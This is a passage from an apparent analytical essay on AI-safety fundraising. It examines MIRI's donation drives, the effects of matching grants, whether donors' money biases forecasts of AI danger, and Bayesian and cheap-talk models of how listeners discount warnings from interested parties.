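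Some of those donors may arrive soon. Pollard reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy across all causes. If much of the money that Anthropic employees can give from spring goes to AI safety, a small donor's gift is worth more this winter than it will be next year. But readers could also fairly conclude that the funding gap is not much of a crisis if it is about to close.

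Diminishing returns also argue against spending a large fund all at once. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model that recommends a yearly rate of spending:

- With a median timeline of ten years, spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if transformative AI has still not arrived.
- With a median of 100 years, spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

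So even a fairly short timeline does not mean a big funder should spend all its money at once. The model's author calls it a toy model, notes that extra money cannot immediately produce more research, and has trouble trusting even the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending. But a gift of $1,000 barely changes the field's total funding, so a small donor's choice is closer to all or nothing.

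*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* also raises the possibility that donors will get a year's notice that such AI is coming. They could then spend everything on projects that work quickly, which is a reason to keep some money back. The value of such notice depends on how fast organisations can use the money, and new safety groups are slow to start. According to *How to turn money into AI safety?*, funders want to see credentials, earlier work and a reputation before they make a first grant. New groups therefore tend to form when researchers join an existing one, build a record there and leave to start their own, which would take more than a year.

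The delay between gift and result matters even without a warning. If h is 30% a year, a project that takes two years to have an effect has about a 51% chance of coming too late. For a project that takes a month, the chance is about 3%. If h is constant, choosing a faster project improves these odds, but giving earlier does not.

Jurkovic argues that if companies fail to make their systems safe in time, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. For people without technical skills, Jurkovic therefore recommends pressing AI companies to slow down voluntarily, lobbying California's government, and lobbying in Washington if an incident much worse than the Hugging Face breach occurs. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in the field are working on plans that are unlikely to succeed in time. An organisation that asks for money because time is short therefore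 gives donors a reason to ask whether its own programme will work soon enough.

### MIRI's 2025 drive

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser combined urgency, a deadline and a matching grant. MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million, with a stretch target of $10 million. SFF had promised $1.6 million if other donors gave the same amount by 31 December.

MIRI expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it could operate for some fifteen months without another donation. The $6 million was the gap between that reserve and the $16 million it would need for two years. MIRI said this cushion would let it hire and plan with more confidence, which is reasonable. But when a donor gives urgently to a charity's reserve, the money is still being saved, at least at first, and the charity decides when to spend it.

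Donors were slow to respond, as MIRI later reported:

| Period or source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations before 25 December | $514,853 |
| Donations from 25 to 31 December | $1,287,584 |
| *of which on 31 December* | *$582,427* |
| All donations, from about 350 donors | $1,802,437 |
| SFF match | $1,600,000 |
| Total for the drive | $3,402,437 |
| Anonymous gift, early 2026 | $2,900,000 |
| Moskovitz's gift, early 2026 | $10,000,000 |

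About 71% of the donated money came in the last seven days, and almost a third on the last day alone. MIRI wrote that many donors "rallied in the final stretch" to secure the match. The match and the drive both ended on 31 December, which was also the last day on which Americans could make a gift and deduct it from that year's taxable income. Charities of every kind raise a lot of money in late December for that reason. The dates of the gifts are therefore not enough to tell how much the match, the drive and the tax deadline each contributed. An organisation could test the effect of a match deadline by offering a random half of its mailing list a match that expires in October.

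The public appeal had a deadline, a match and a bestselling book behind it, but it reached only 57% of its $6 million target. Of the money raised, 62% came from 155 returning donors and the rest from 195 new ones. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices had been falling, which may have kept some past supporters away. In January, an anonymous donor with no deadline to meet offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Moskovitz, who had no deadline either, gave shortly afterwards.

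### What a matching grant adds

Fundraisers like matches because a match appears to double a donor's money. In the best-known test, reported in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List sent letters to more than 50,000 people who had previously given to a US nonprofit. A randomly chosen third got an ordinary appeal. The rest learned that another donor would match their gifts at $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar they gave.

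Karlan and List's working paper reports that the matching offer made people 22% more likely to give and raised 19% more money per letter, not counting the matching money itself. Few people answer such letters, so the 22% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 1.8% of people giving without a match to 2.2% with one. Offering $3 per dollar instead of $1 made no difference, though it should have attracted more donors if they were looking for a bargain. More likely, the match caught their attention or made them think that somebody with money trusted the charity.

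According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, the match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect in the others. That makes it risky to apply the 19% average elsewhere. If it did hold for MIRI, donors would have given about $1.51 million without the match, and the offer would have drawn about $290,000 more. But MIRI's average gift was around $5,000, and people may well think harder about giving that much than about sending a small cheque in reply to a letter.

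Whether a match doubles a gift depends on what the matching donor would otherwise have done. The terms of MIRI's match were strict, but without the match SFF might have given MIRI an ordinary grant. If that grant would have been $1.2 million, the match brought MIRI only $400,000 more, or 25 cents for each of the first 1.6 million dollars that donors gave. And if SFF would otherwise have given that $400,000 to another AI safety group, the field gained nothing from the match itself.

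A donor's effect on the match also depends on the other donors. If the drive was going to pass $1.6 million anyway, one more gift released no extra money from SFF. On Christmas Eve, with about a third of that sum raised, reaching it looked far from certain, so a donor that day had good reason to think their gift would count double. But if the anonymous donor who gave in January would have filled whatever gap remained, every extra unmatched dollar raised in December only reduced the January gift by a dollar. MIRI could not have known this when it wrote the appeal.

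MIRI's history gives the sceptics some support. In his summer appeal, Soares (2015) explained that there would be no match that year because the large donors who would normally have funded one were giving to the drive directly. Those donors evidently did not need small donors to go first, so they would presumably have given some of the matching money in earlier years anyway.

Matches for employees are somewhat different, because they are closer to a part of people's pay that they lose if they don't use it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched its early employees' donations at three to one, and that the company says about half its staff take part in donation matching.

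Other funders have tried to do without donation matching. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, lets funders who like the same project split its cost without committing any money in advance. This avoids the question of whose gift caused whose, at least among the large donors who use the platform. But it doesn't offer small donors a message as simple as "your gift will be doubled".

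### "In terms of weeks, not months"

The appeals of late 2026 are more urgent than MIRI's. On 25 November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) introduced a list of groups that organise the public around AI. Gates wrote that the window for slowing AI down was probably short, and that more funding would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Gates added that groups that lack money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they might have achieved something ambitious. Most of the groups had written their own descriptions, which nobody had independently checked.

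A short timeline does not by itself make a few weeks matter much. On Jurkovic's forecast of an even chance by early 2028, a two-month delay reduces a gift's expected value by about 9%. That loss is worth avoiding, but it is smaller than the difference between a good charity and a mediocre one, and a donor might sensibly spend the two months finding out which is which. Giving within weeks rather than months is decisive only if something specific happens in between, such as a vote, a payroll the group cannot meet or a job candidate going elsewhere. Gates also says that moving money and turning it into results both take time. This is a good reason to start early, but it also means that money sent this week may do nothing for months.

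Humans in Control (2026), which Gates founded in January 2026, plans over a much longer period. It wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 presidential election, so that the winner acts on them in early 2029. It trains volunteers to recruit and lead others, mainly in states that vote early in the primaries, and asks for small recurring donations and large multi-year commitments. Under Jurkovic's forecast, there is more than a 70% chance that superintelligence will have arrived by early 2029. The plan makes more sense for people who expect AI to take longer, or who think public pressure might slow it down. The two appeals are compatible, because a campaign for 2028 can still need organisers this month, but the urgency then comes mainly from the time it takes to build a movement rather than from when superintelligence will arrive.

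Some groups could spend a gift almost at once. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, the web page of two linked campaign groups, calls their work "literally the most effective way to spend money right now". The groups pay no salaries and spend the money on advertisements, a chatbot that argues that the danger is real, and copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for influential people. They report clicks for as little as 10 cents and say that, on average, chatbot users moved nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds. These measurements are more than many appeals offer, but they don't show whether users still felt the same a month later or did anything about it, and they fall far short of supporting the claim that this is the most effective way to spend money.

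Donors have been told before that now is the time to give. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, from December 2024, recommended the Center for AI Safety and said it could use more than the $2.7 million that SFF had given to it and its political arm. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, by a donor who reviewed much of the field, listed the Center as good but not short of funds. That donor's top five included MIRI and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. ControlAI, another campaign group, and Lightcone were in a second tier, to fund if there were more money. Two well-informed people thus disagreed in the same season about whether one charity needed money, and the
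 call to give now did not help either of them decide.

Groups outside AI also use this language. In *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the small think tank Balsa Research asks for $650,000, saying this is "an unusually important time" to reform the Jones Act, a century-old US law that limits which ships may carry goods between American ports. Balsa gives a reason that anyone can check. A broad waiver of the law began in March 2026 and is due to expire in February 2027, so researchers can study what happens to shipping in the meantime.

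### Two critical moments, ten years apart

In 2015, Soares wrote of a "critical moment" and said that "time is of the essence". Ten years later, MIRI wrote that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity". Someone who has read both might reasonably wonder whether donors are always told that the present is especially important.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for urgency | New interest in AI safety might fade or turn to short-term projects | Companies are racing to build superintelligence |
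| Main use of the money | Technical research | Public warnings and policy work |
| Reserve MIRI wanted | Twelve months | Two years |
| Targets | Five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $6 million, stretch target $10 million |
| Raised from donors | $631,957 | $1,802,437 |

The two claims are different, which counts in MIRI's favour. In 2015 Soares said only that most leading researchers expected AI to rival human intelligence some time this century, not that superintelligence was close. He urged donors to give then because he feared the field would lose its momentum. A conference in Puerto Rico that January had brought safety researchers together with prominent AI scientists, and an open letter and $10 million from Musk had followed. The field kept its momentum, perhaps because early donors helped, or perhaps because it was never in much danger of losing it.

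Soares also predicted that donations to MIRI in 2015 would go much further than donations several years later, which can be roughly tested. A donor who instead invested $1,000 at 7% would have had about $1,970 by 2025, so his advice was right over that period if a dollar in 2015 did at least twice as much good as a dollar in 2025. That seems likely for AI safety as a whole, because the field was tiny and a little money could launch careers. It is less clear for MIRI, which stopped treating technical research as its main work in about 2022 and turned to warning people about the dangers of AI. If the window MIRI described in 2025 really is especially important, some of its 2015 donors might have done better to wait.

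If a group calls every year critical, donors can't tell which years really are, and people may stop listening after repeated alarms. MIRI has not done this. It ran no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024, although ChatGPT's release in 2022 and the extinction statement of 2023 would have given it an excellent opening. It says it didn't need one because donors had been generous in 2020 and 2021. The timing of MIRI's appeals therefore depends more on its finances than on the state of AI. Needing money is a good reason to hold a fundraiser, but donors who want to know how urgent the danger is will need other evidence.

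## Does the need for money distort forecasts of danger?

MIRI's fundraisers depend more on its bank balance than on the state of AI. Its forecasts might still be biased towards whatever keeps donors giving, and the same suspicion applies to any AI risk organisation that relies on donations. People who raise this suspicion often mean different things. Money could affect what the public hears in at least four ways, only one of which requires anyone to overstate the danger.

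| How it could work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Believers select themselves into the field | People held their views before anyone paid them, and unpaid volunteers are about as worried as staff |
| Funders keep alive the groups that share their view | Sceptical groups apply for grants and fail, while few individuals change their minds |
| Staff exaggerate | Public estimates are higher than private ones and rise when money is short, and events arrive later than forecast |
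| Staff stay silent about doubts | Doubts come out in confidential surveys, or after people leave |

Self-selection would happen to some extent even if nobody in the field earned a salary. In the other three cases, money affects which opinions reach the public.

### Taylor on timelines

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) that there is constant economic pressure to predict early dates for advanced AI. She reasoned that anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if advanced AI is possible soon. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By her account, the European Union gave it €1.3 billion, and many people considered it a failure by 2013.

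Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a $400 million attempt to build artificial intelligence. When the project ended in disappointment ten years later, The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get more support from the US government.

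Taylor also complained of secrecy. A respected person in the field had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might bring advanced AI closer. An organisation that announces a short timeline can give the same reason for withholding its evidence, and outsiders then can't tell whether it is being careful or bluffing.

Taylor put most of this down to motivated reasoning and didn't think that most of these people were consciously lying. Scott Alexander objected that "scam" and "lie" were the wrong words for an honest report of biased thinking. He also thought she could have made an equally persuasive list of biases towards long timelines. Most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked at nonprofits, so he thought evidence that businesses were too optimistic proved little. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written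 an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias without lying.

One reader wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019 because researchers feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, as it had in earlier "AI winters". Another wrote that researchers who say human-level AI is far away but today's AI will transform industry get most of the benefits of hype and none of the awkward questions. On the other side, a reader argued that think tanks and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, since they sell advice about it.

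An AI risk organisation that cared only about money would probably forecast advanced AI in five to fifteen years, with a risk high enough to alarm people and low enough that a gift might help. If advanced AI were fifty years away, donors could wait, and if it were due next spring, most programmes couldn't finish in time. In a survey from February 2026, leaders of the field gave a median risk of 25% and a median date of 2033, which are about the figures that would best suit fundraising. That is grounds for some suspicion, but not much, because the figures would suit fundraising just as well if they were accurate.

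### Hoffman on trust

Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, wrote about how a movement comes to trust itself in "Effective Altruism is Self-Recommending" (2017). In his account, effective altruists first told people that money goes much further in poor countries and named some charities as examples. Then they asked donors to trust their recommendations, including for strange-sounding projects that their friends ran. Finally, they asked donors to give money to people the effective altruists trusted. The Centre for Effective Altruism had just launched four funds for donors, and all the managers came from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

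Hoffman complained that at each stage the movement treated the trust it had already received as a reason to ask for more. GiveWell judged its own impact largely by its web traffic and the money people gave on its advice. It had estimated that VillageReach, a charity working on immunisation in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000. GiveWell later dropped the charity from its list, but its impact page still counted the money it had sent to the charity. Then Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in a deal that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Hoffman thought that by buying a share of control, Open Philanthropy was claiming better judgement than the people already in charge, and that nobody had checked whether its earlier judgements had worked out.

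The essay's argument also applies to forecasts, though they aren't its main subject. A funder who is convinced of the danger pays researchers who agree, and then takes their agreement as confirmation. This can happen even if nobody exaggerates or is wrong.

Some of the replies were effective. One reader found a GiveWell post from March 2012 admitting that a second look at the VillageReach evidence had "raised significant questions", and Hoffman conceded that the post was straightforward, though hard to find. Another said that wanting a board seat means only that you have something useful to add. A third expected the new funds to report their successes and failures, because donors would leave if the funds performed badly. Someone who looked a year later found lists of grants and dollar amounts but nothing about results.

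Hoffman's loop may be harder to break for AI risk than for global health. GiveWell could have gone back to Mozambique and counted results, but forecasts of AI risk may have no results to check them against.

### Andreessen on motives

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, brought the charge to a much larger audience in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the ban because they profited from it. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that the professionals who study AI safety, ethics and risk "are paid to be doomers".

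Andreessen admitted that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, that it is not alive and wants nothing, and that the fear of it killing everyone is a category error. But software can do damage without being alive, as the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face showed. Andreessen also asked, fairly, what observation would prove the doomers wrong.

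An advocate's salary is very weak evidence that their forecasts are distorted. Structural engineers are paid to worry about bridges, and we don't conclude from this that bridges are safe. All four ways in the table involve people drawing salaries, so we can't use the salaries to tell which of them is at work. Andreessen also compared the movement to an apocalypse cult, which is nearly the opposite accusation, because cult members usually believe what they say.

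His own firm invests in AI, so his interest runs the other way. This makes it more telling that another investor disagreed with him. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* accepted everything he had written about the benefits and objected to his dismissal of the risks, although the firm puts money into AI startups and has no obvious reason to alarm anybody. (Critics also accuse AI companies of using warnings as marketing, a different charge about different people.)

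### Pressure to say less

Nate Soares believes most distortion understates the danger rather than exaggerating it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he accused many of his colleagues, especially in Washington, of hiding how frightened they are. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

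Soares's other main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have roughly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction, and to write rules strong enough for that danger. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped write the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report, and politicians notice the inconsistency. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

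Soares had slightly better evidence that bluntness works from the search for endorsements for his and Yudkowsky's book. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and famous people they didn't know rarely answered. Soares's essay also asked readers to pre-order the book, so he had something to gain from concluding that bluntness works.

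Soares's colleagues disagreed about how common this timidity is. One sceptic couldn't think of anyone who had held back in front of officials for the reason he gave, and thought Washington had become more receptive because AI had improved, rather than because speakers had become braver. But the person who featured the essay on LessWrong wrote that they wished they had been less cautious in public.

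People can also face consequences for saying that they are less worried than their colleagues. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, wrote publicly that he was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, though he worried about concentrated power and put the chance of AI being bad for people overall at 15%. He supported faster development so that his family and friends could benefit sooner. Some people in the field had assumed that Epoch existed to reduce existential risk, and one of them complained that donors had supported researchers who then left to start an AI company. The critic felt bad about singling out Epoch, because its openness had exposed it to criticism, and guessed that for each group as candid, at least three others only pretended to care about the risk. Such reactions could discourage grant applicants who share Sevilla's opinions from stating them.

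Staff therefore have reasons to keep quiet about both their doubts and their fears. Which reasons are stronger probably depends on the audience. The same person may understate their alarm when talking to an official and not mention their doubts to donors.

### Which came first, the belief or the money

The founders of the field held their views before there was much money in it. MIRI's staff turned from speeding up AI to warning about it around 2005, about a decade before Open Philanthropy began its AI programme. In 2009 the whole organisation ran on about half a million dollars, so someone looking for an easy living in 2005 would have had little reason to choose this work.

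Some prominent scientists also came to worry about AI with no obvious financial reason. In the argument over Taylor's essay, a reader listed Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the scientists who had said that human-level AI was far away. In 2023, Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause, and Hinton left Google and began warning people about AI. Both already had secure careers. Bengio did found a safety nonprofit that takes donations, but not until two years after he signed the letter.

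None of this covers people who joined the field later. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and a graduate who joins now can expect a decent salary. To learn whether the money changed these people's opinions, someone would have had to ask them for a forecast before they applied for the job and again a few years later. Nobody seems to have done this on any scale.

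MIRI's record is a better test of exaggeration, because it covers times when the organisation needed money and times when it didn't. If MIRI exaggerated danger to raise money, it should have sounded most alarmed when it was short of funds. In late 2024 it told supporters that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international halt. In the same update, MIRI called off a planned fundraiser because it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and wrote, "We aren't in urgent need of more funds". When a reader complained that the update gave donors few reasons to choose MIRI, a member of its communications team agreed that it was reasonable to wait until the following year.

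It was awkward for MIRI, as a charity, to say that two decades of its main work had not succeeded, but doing so was not wholly against its interest. That failure was also its argument for a new programme of public warnings, which MIRI thought might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler. The update also invited donations as a sign of interest. Even so, MIRI had gone six years without a fundraiser, so it was not raising as much money as it could from people's fear.

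The most alarming message has not attracted the most money, either. When MIRI did appeal for donations in December 2025, it raised $3.4 million including the match, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Moskovitz's $10 million came soon afterwards, so extreme pessimism does not put off every large donor. But someone who wanted only to maximise grant income would probably do better with a moderate estimate of the danger and a research agenda.

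### Whether people without a stake agree

The survey of February 2026 covered attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

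The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Only 22% of respondents thought the chance was at least 50% by 2030, but 73% thought so for 2035.

The lowest risk any of the 59 gave was 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers answered more than two years earlier and were asked only about AI, while the summit's question covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause. One summit respondent put the risk of extinction alone below 10% and thought disempowerment more likely. Still, the difference in wording would have to be very large to explain a fivefold gap in the medians.

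One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then reported the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser answered that many attendees probably filled in the survey before they read the memos, but this doesn't address how the attendees were chosen. Another commenter noted that people who think AGI is far off are unlikely to become leaders in AI safety, so the sample is skewed towards early dates for AGI as well as high estimates of its risk.

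AI researchers are not neutral judges either, because many earn their living by making AI more capable. Forecasters with a good general record are closer to neutral. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters thought the milder kind of AI disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, but there is far less agreement about extinction. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven answered zero, and the middle 90% of the other answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

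Outsiders broadly accept that AI will probably do serious harm, but many of them think irreversible harm is much less likely than AI safety leaders do. Exaggeration by staff could produce such a gap, but it would be odd for people to inflate their figures in a survey of colleagues. The leaders' other answers did not read like an appeal for money either. They leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves, and only 15% picked technical safety research as a field that most needed much more money. In memos written for the meeting, they broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than funding, which is surprising because their organisations depend on grants and the claim weakens the case for giving them more.

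### Forecasts that have started to come due

Taylor's charge can be partly checked, because seven years have passed. She ended her essay with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029, and she took it as a sign of how many people had been duped. No AI system of 2019 could have carried out the Hugging Face breach, and few people would now call the executives' prediction absurd. The executives may still turn out to be wrong, since no system yet meets the summit's definition.

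Mainstream opinion at the time has held up worse. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, used to tell audiences that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines". In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date had moved up to 2047. One participant in the argument over Taylor's essay returned to it after six years and wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and that the boosters had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives".

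Sceptics have continued to make predictions. *My AI predictions for 2027* forecast that people would broadly acknowledge that language models had reached a plateau and would be discussing what kind of AI had to replace them. There is a year left, but progress has shown no sign of levelling off. In January 2025, *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) compared the mood in AI with that in the self-driving car industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Far fewer ever went into service. The comparison was a sensible warning about announcements, though AI in general has moved faster since then than driverless cars did after 2018.

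People who are alarmed about AI have also made wrong forecasts, or at least moved their dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives around that year, drew nearly a million visitors to its website within weeks, which a critic credited to its mixture of a gripping story and apparently rigorous research. That is an incentive to be dramatic, even if the reward is attention rather than money. But when the sceptic who made the earlier predictions argued that timelines were longer than 2027, someone from the other side replied that "we actually all agree on that". By January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, gave a range for superintelligence with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2195. Few readers of the scenario can have seen that range. Someone trying to frighten donors would not have published it, although it is so wide that almost no outcome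 could prove it wrong.

Some campaigners would rather stop debating when advanced AI will arrive. *Enough about AI timelines*, written by the leader of PauseAI US in 2025, argues that most updates to timelines don't matter for decisions, because an indefinite pause on advanced AI makes sense whether it is near or far. Yet PauseAI US depends on donations, which gave it a financial incentive to treat each new forecast as an emergency.

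If money was shortening timelines before 2020, it did not shorten them enough to make them less accurate than the cautious forecasts of the time. This result is weaker evidence about predictions made since 2024, when far more money was available and AI was already impressive. It also covers only forecasts of when AI will arrive, and estimates of the danger are harder to check. A timeline can be proved wrong when its date passes, but each year of survival does little to test an estimated 25% chance of extinction by 2100.

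### Telling the four apart

Self-selection is the best-supported explanation for the field's high estimates of danger. The earliest believers were worried before there was money in it, and the field's leaders give higher estimates than almost any outside group, as one would expect if people join because they are already worried.

Exaggeration of the danger has the least support as a general explanation, though individual appeals may well contain some. The clearest overclaims by AI risk organisations have been about what a donation achieves, such as Salamon's claim of eight lives per dollar and the campaign that calls itself literally the most effective way to spend money. Fundraisers may exaggerate the value of the gift more than the size of the threat, as one would expect, since most of them seem to believe in the threat already.

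The evidence that people keep quiet about their views comes from a few people's testimony: Taylor's about the colleague who discouraged her, Soares's about the dinner, and the critic's about Epoch. The silence is probably real, but no one has measured how much of it comes from people hiding doubt and how much from people hiding fear. In 2019 Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, and that survey would still be worth running.

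Selection by funders is the hardest effect to isolate, because it produces the same mix of views as self-selection. Suppose 200 of 1,000 graduates think AI is very dangerous. If 10% of the worried graduates and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field has 20 worried people and 8 unworried ones, so 71% are worried. The share is the same if 5% of each group applies and a funder supports all 10 worried applicants but only 4 of the 40 unworried ones. Everyone is sincere in both cases, and no survey of the people who got in could distinguish the two. That would require seeing the 36 applications the funder turned down.

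## How listeners should and do discount a warning from an interested party

A donor or voter who hears a warning knows roughly how the speaker earns a living but cannot look through a funder's rejected applications. To decide how much to believe, they can use Bayes's rule, which Karnofsky applied to charities' estimates. They need to know how likely the danger seemed beforehand, and how often this kind of speaker would warn if the danger were grave and if it were not.

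Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that the danger from AI is grave. An expert with nothing to gain would warn 80% of the time if the danger is grave and 20% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 cases like this, the danger is grave in 100, and the expert warns in 80 of those and in 180 of the other 900. So 80 of the 260 warnings are right, and the listener's belief should rise to about 31%.

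| Speaker | Warns if danger is grave | Warns if it isn't | Ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Pays dearly for warning | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% | 7.4% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. How much a warning moves the listener depends on the ratio between the speaker's chance of warning when the danger is real and their chance of warning when it isn't. Of the three speakers, the one who gains by warning is the most likely to speak up about a real danger, but moves the listener least because they would probably have given the same warning without one.

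An interest therefore weakens a warning without refuting it. Even if the speaker would have warned no matter what, the listener's belief stays at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the speaker is more likely to warn when the danger is slight, which would be strange behaviour for a fundraiser. A critic who points out that MIRI depends on donations has given a reason to put less weight on MIRI's word, but no reason to think that AI is safe. The last column also suggests that listeners should pay most attention to an interested party when it speaks against its interest. The public would learn far more from an AI risk organisation's announcement that it had stopped worrying than from its next warning.

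Often the listener can't tell which kind of speaker they are hearing. If the speaker is equally likely to be the expert with nothing to gain or the one who profits, a warning raises belief only to 17%, so the honest expert loses credibility because of the other. Ten interested speakers would raise belief to 58% if each had judged the matter independently, but they should count as one if they all copied their opinion from the same person.

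This discounting applies to claims that the listener accepts on the speaker's word. An argument that the listener can check is as good or bad as its premises, whoever was paid to make it, and rejecting it because of its source is the genetic fallacy. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened whether a campaigner or an investor mentions it. But a fundraiser can offer five sound arguments for alarm and omit six against it, and checking the five won't reveal the omission. The case that AI threatens extinction also includes steps that hardly any layperson can check, such as whether training can give an AI system reliable goals, so most people have to rely on testimony for them.

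### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't verify. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

In a simple version of their model, the danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows the number. The listener wants to respond with exactly that much effort, but the speaker wants 10 points more. If the listener took exact figures at face value, the speaker would add 10. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the speaker would start adding 20, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

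The speaker can still credibly make a less precise report, saying only whether the danger is below or above 30. The listener then responds with 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A speaker who knows that the danger is exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so they have no reason to lie. Anyone who knows of a smaller danger prefers 15, and anyone who knows of a larger one prefers 65. If the speaker wants only 5 extra points, they can credibly distinguish three levels of danger. If they want more than 25, the listener can learn nothing from their report.

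In this model, a donor who hears "a 25% chance of extinction" from someone who wants a slightly larger response than the facts justify should conclude only that the risk is high. But the model has only one round, while real organisations make claims year after year and can lose credibility if they are caught exaggerating.

A costly signal can convey more, but only if sending it is harder for insincere speakers than for sincere ones. If warning became unpleasant for everybody, so that the expert's chances of warning fell from 80% and 20% to 40% and 10%, the ratio would still be 4. Leaving a well-paid job is more informative, because someone who privately thinks the danger is small has less reason to go. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is probably an example. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as sincere. MIRI's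 2024 decision to call off a fundraiser in the same message that predicted disaster is probably another example.

The 53% in the table applies to a speaker the listener had picked in advance. In a company of 1,000 people who all fit that row, about 30 would resign with a warning even if the danger were slight, and about 300 if it were grave. News that one of them has resigned is therefore weak evidence that the danger is grave. The number who resign with a warning is much better evidence, but newspapers seldom report it.

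### When people know who paid, or what the speaker wants

People do discount interested sources, though not always in line with the arithmetic. In "A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures" (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries named the funder as a drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named no funder. Doctors put more trust in the rigorous trials. They were also about half as willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial as if the NIH had, and they marked down the rigorous trials along with the weak ones. Marking down even rigorous trials is defensible, since companies choose which trials to run and publish. But doctors can check a trial's methods, so one would expect the funder's name to matter less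 when the methods are good.

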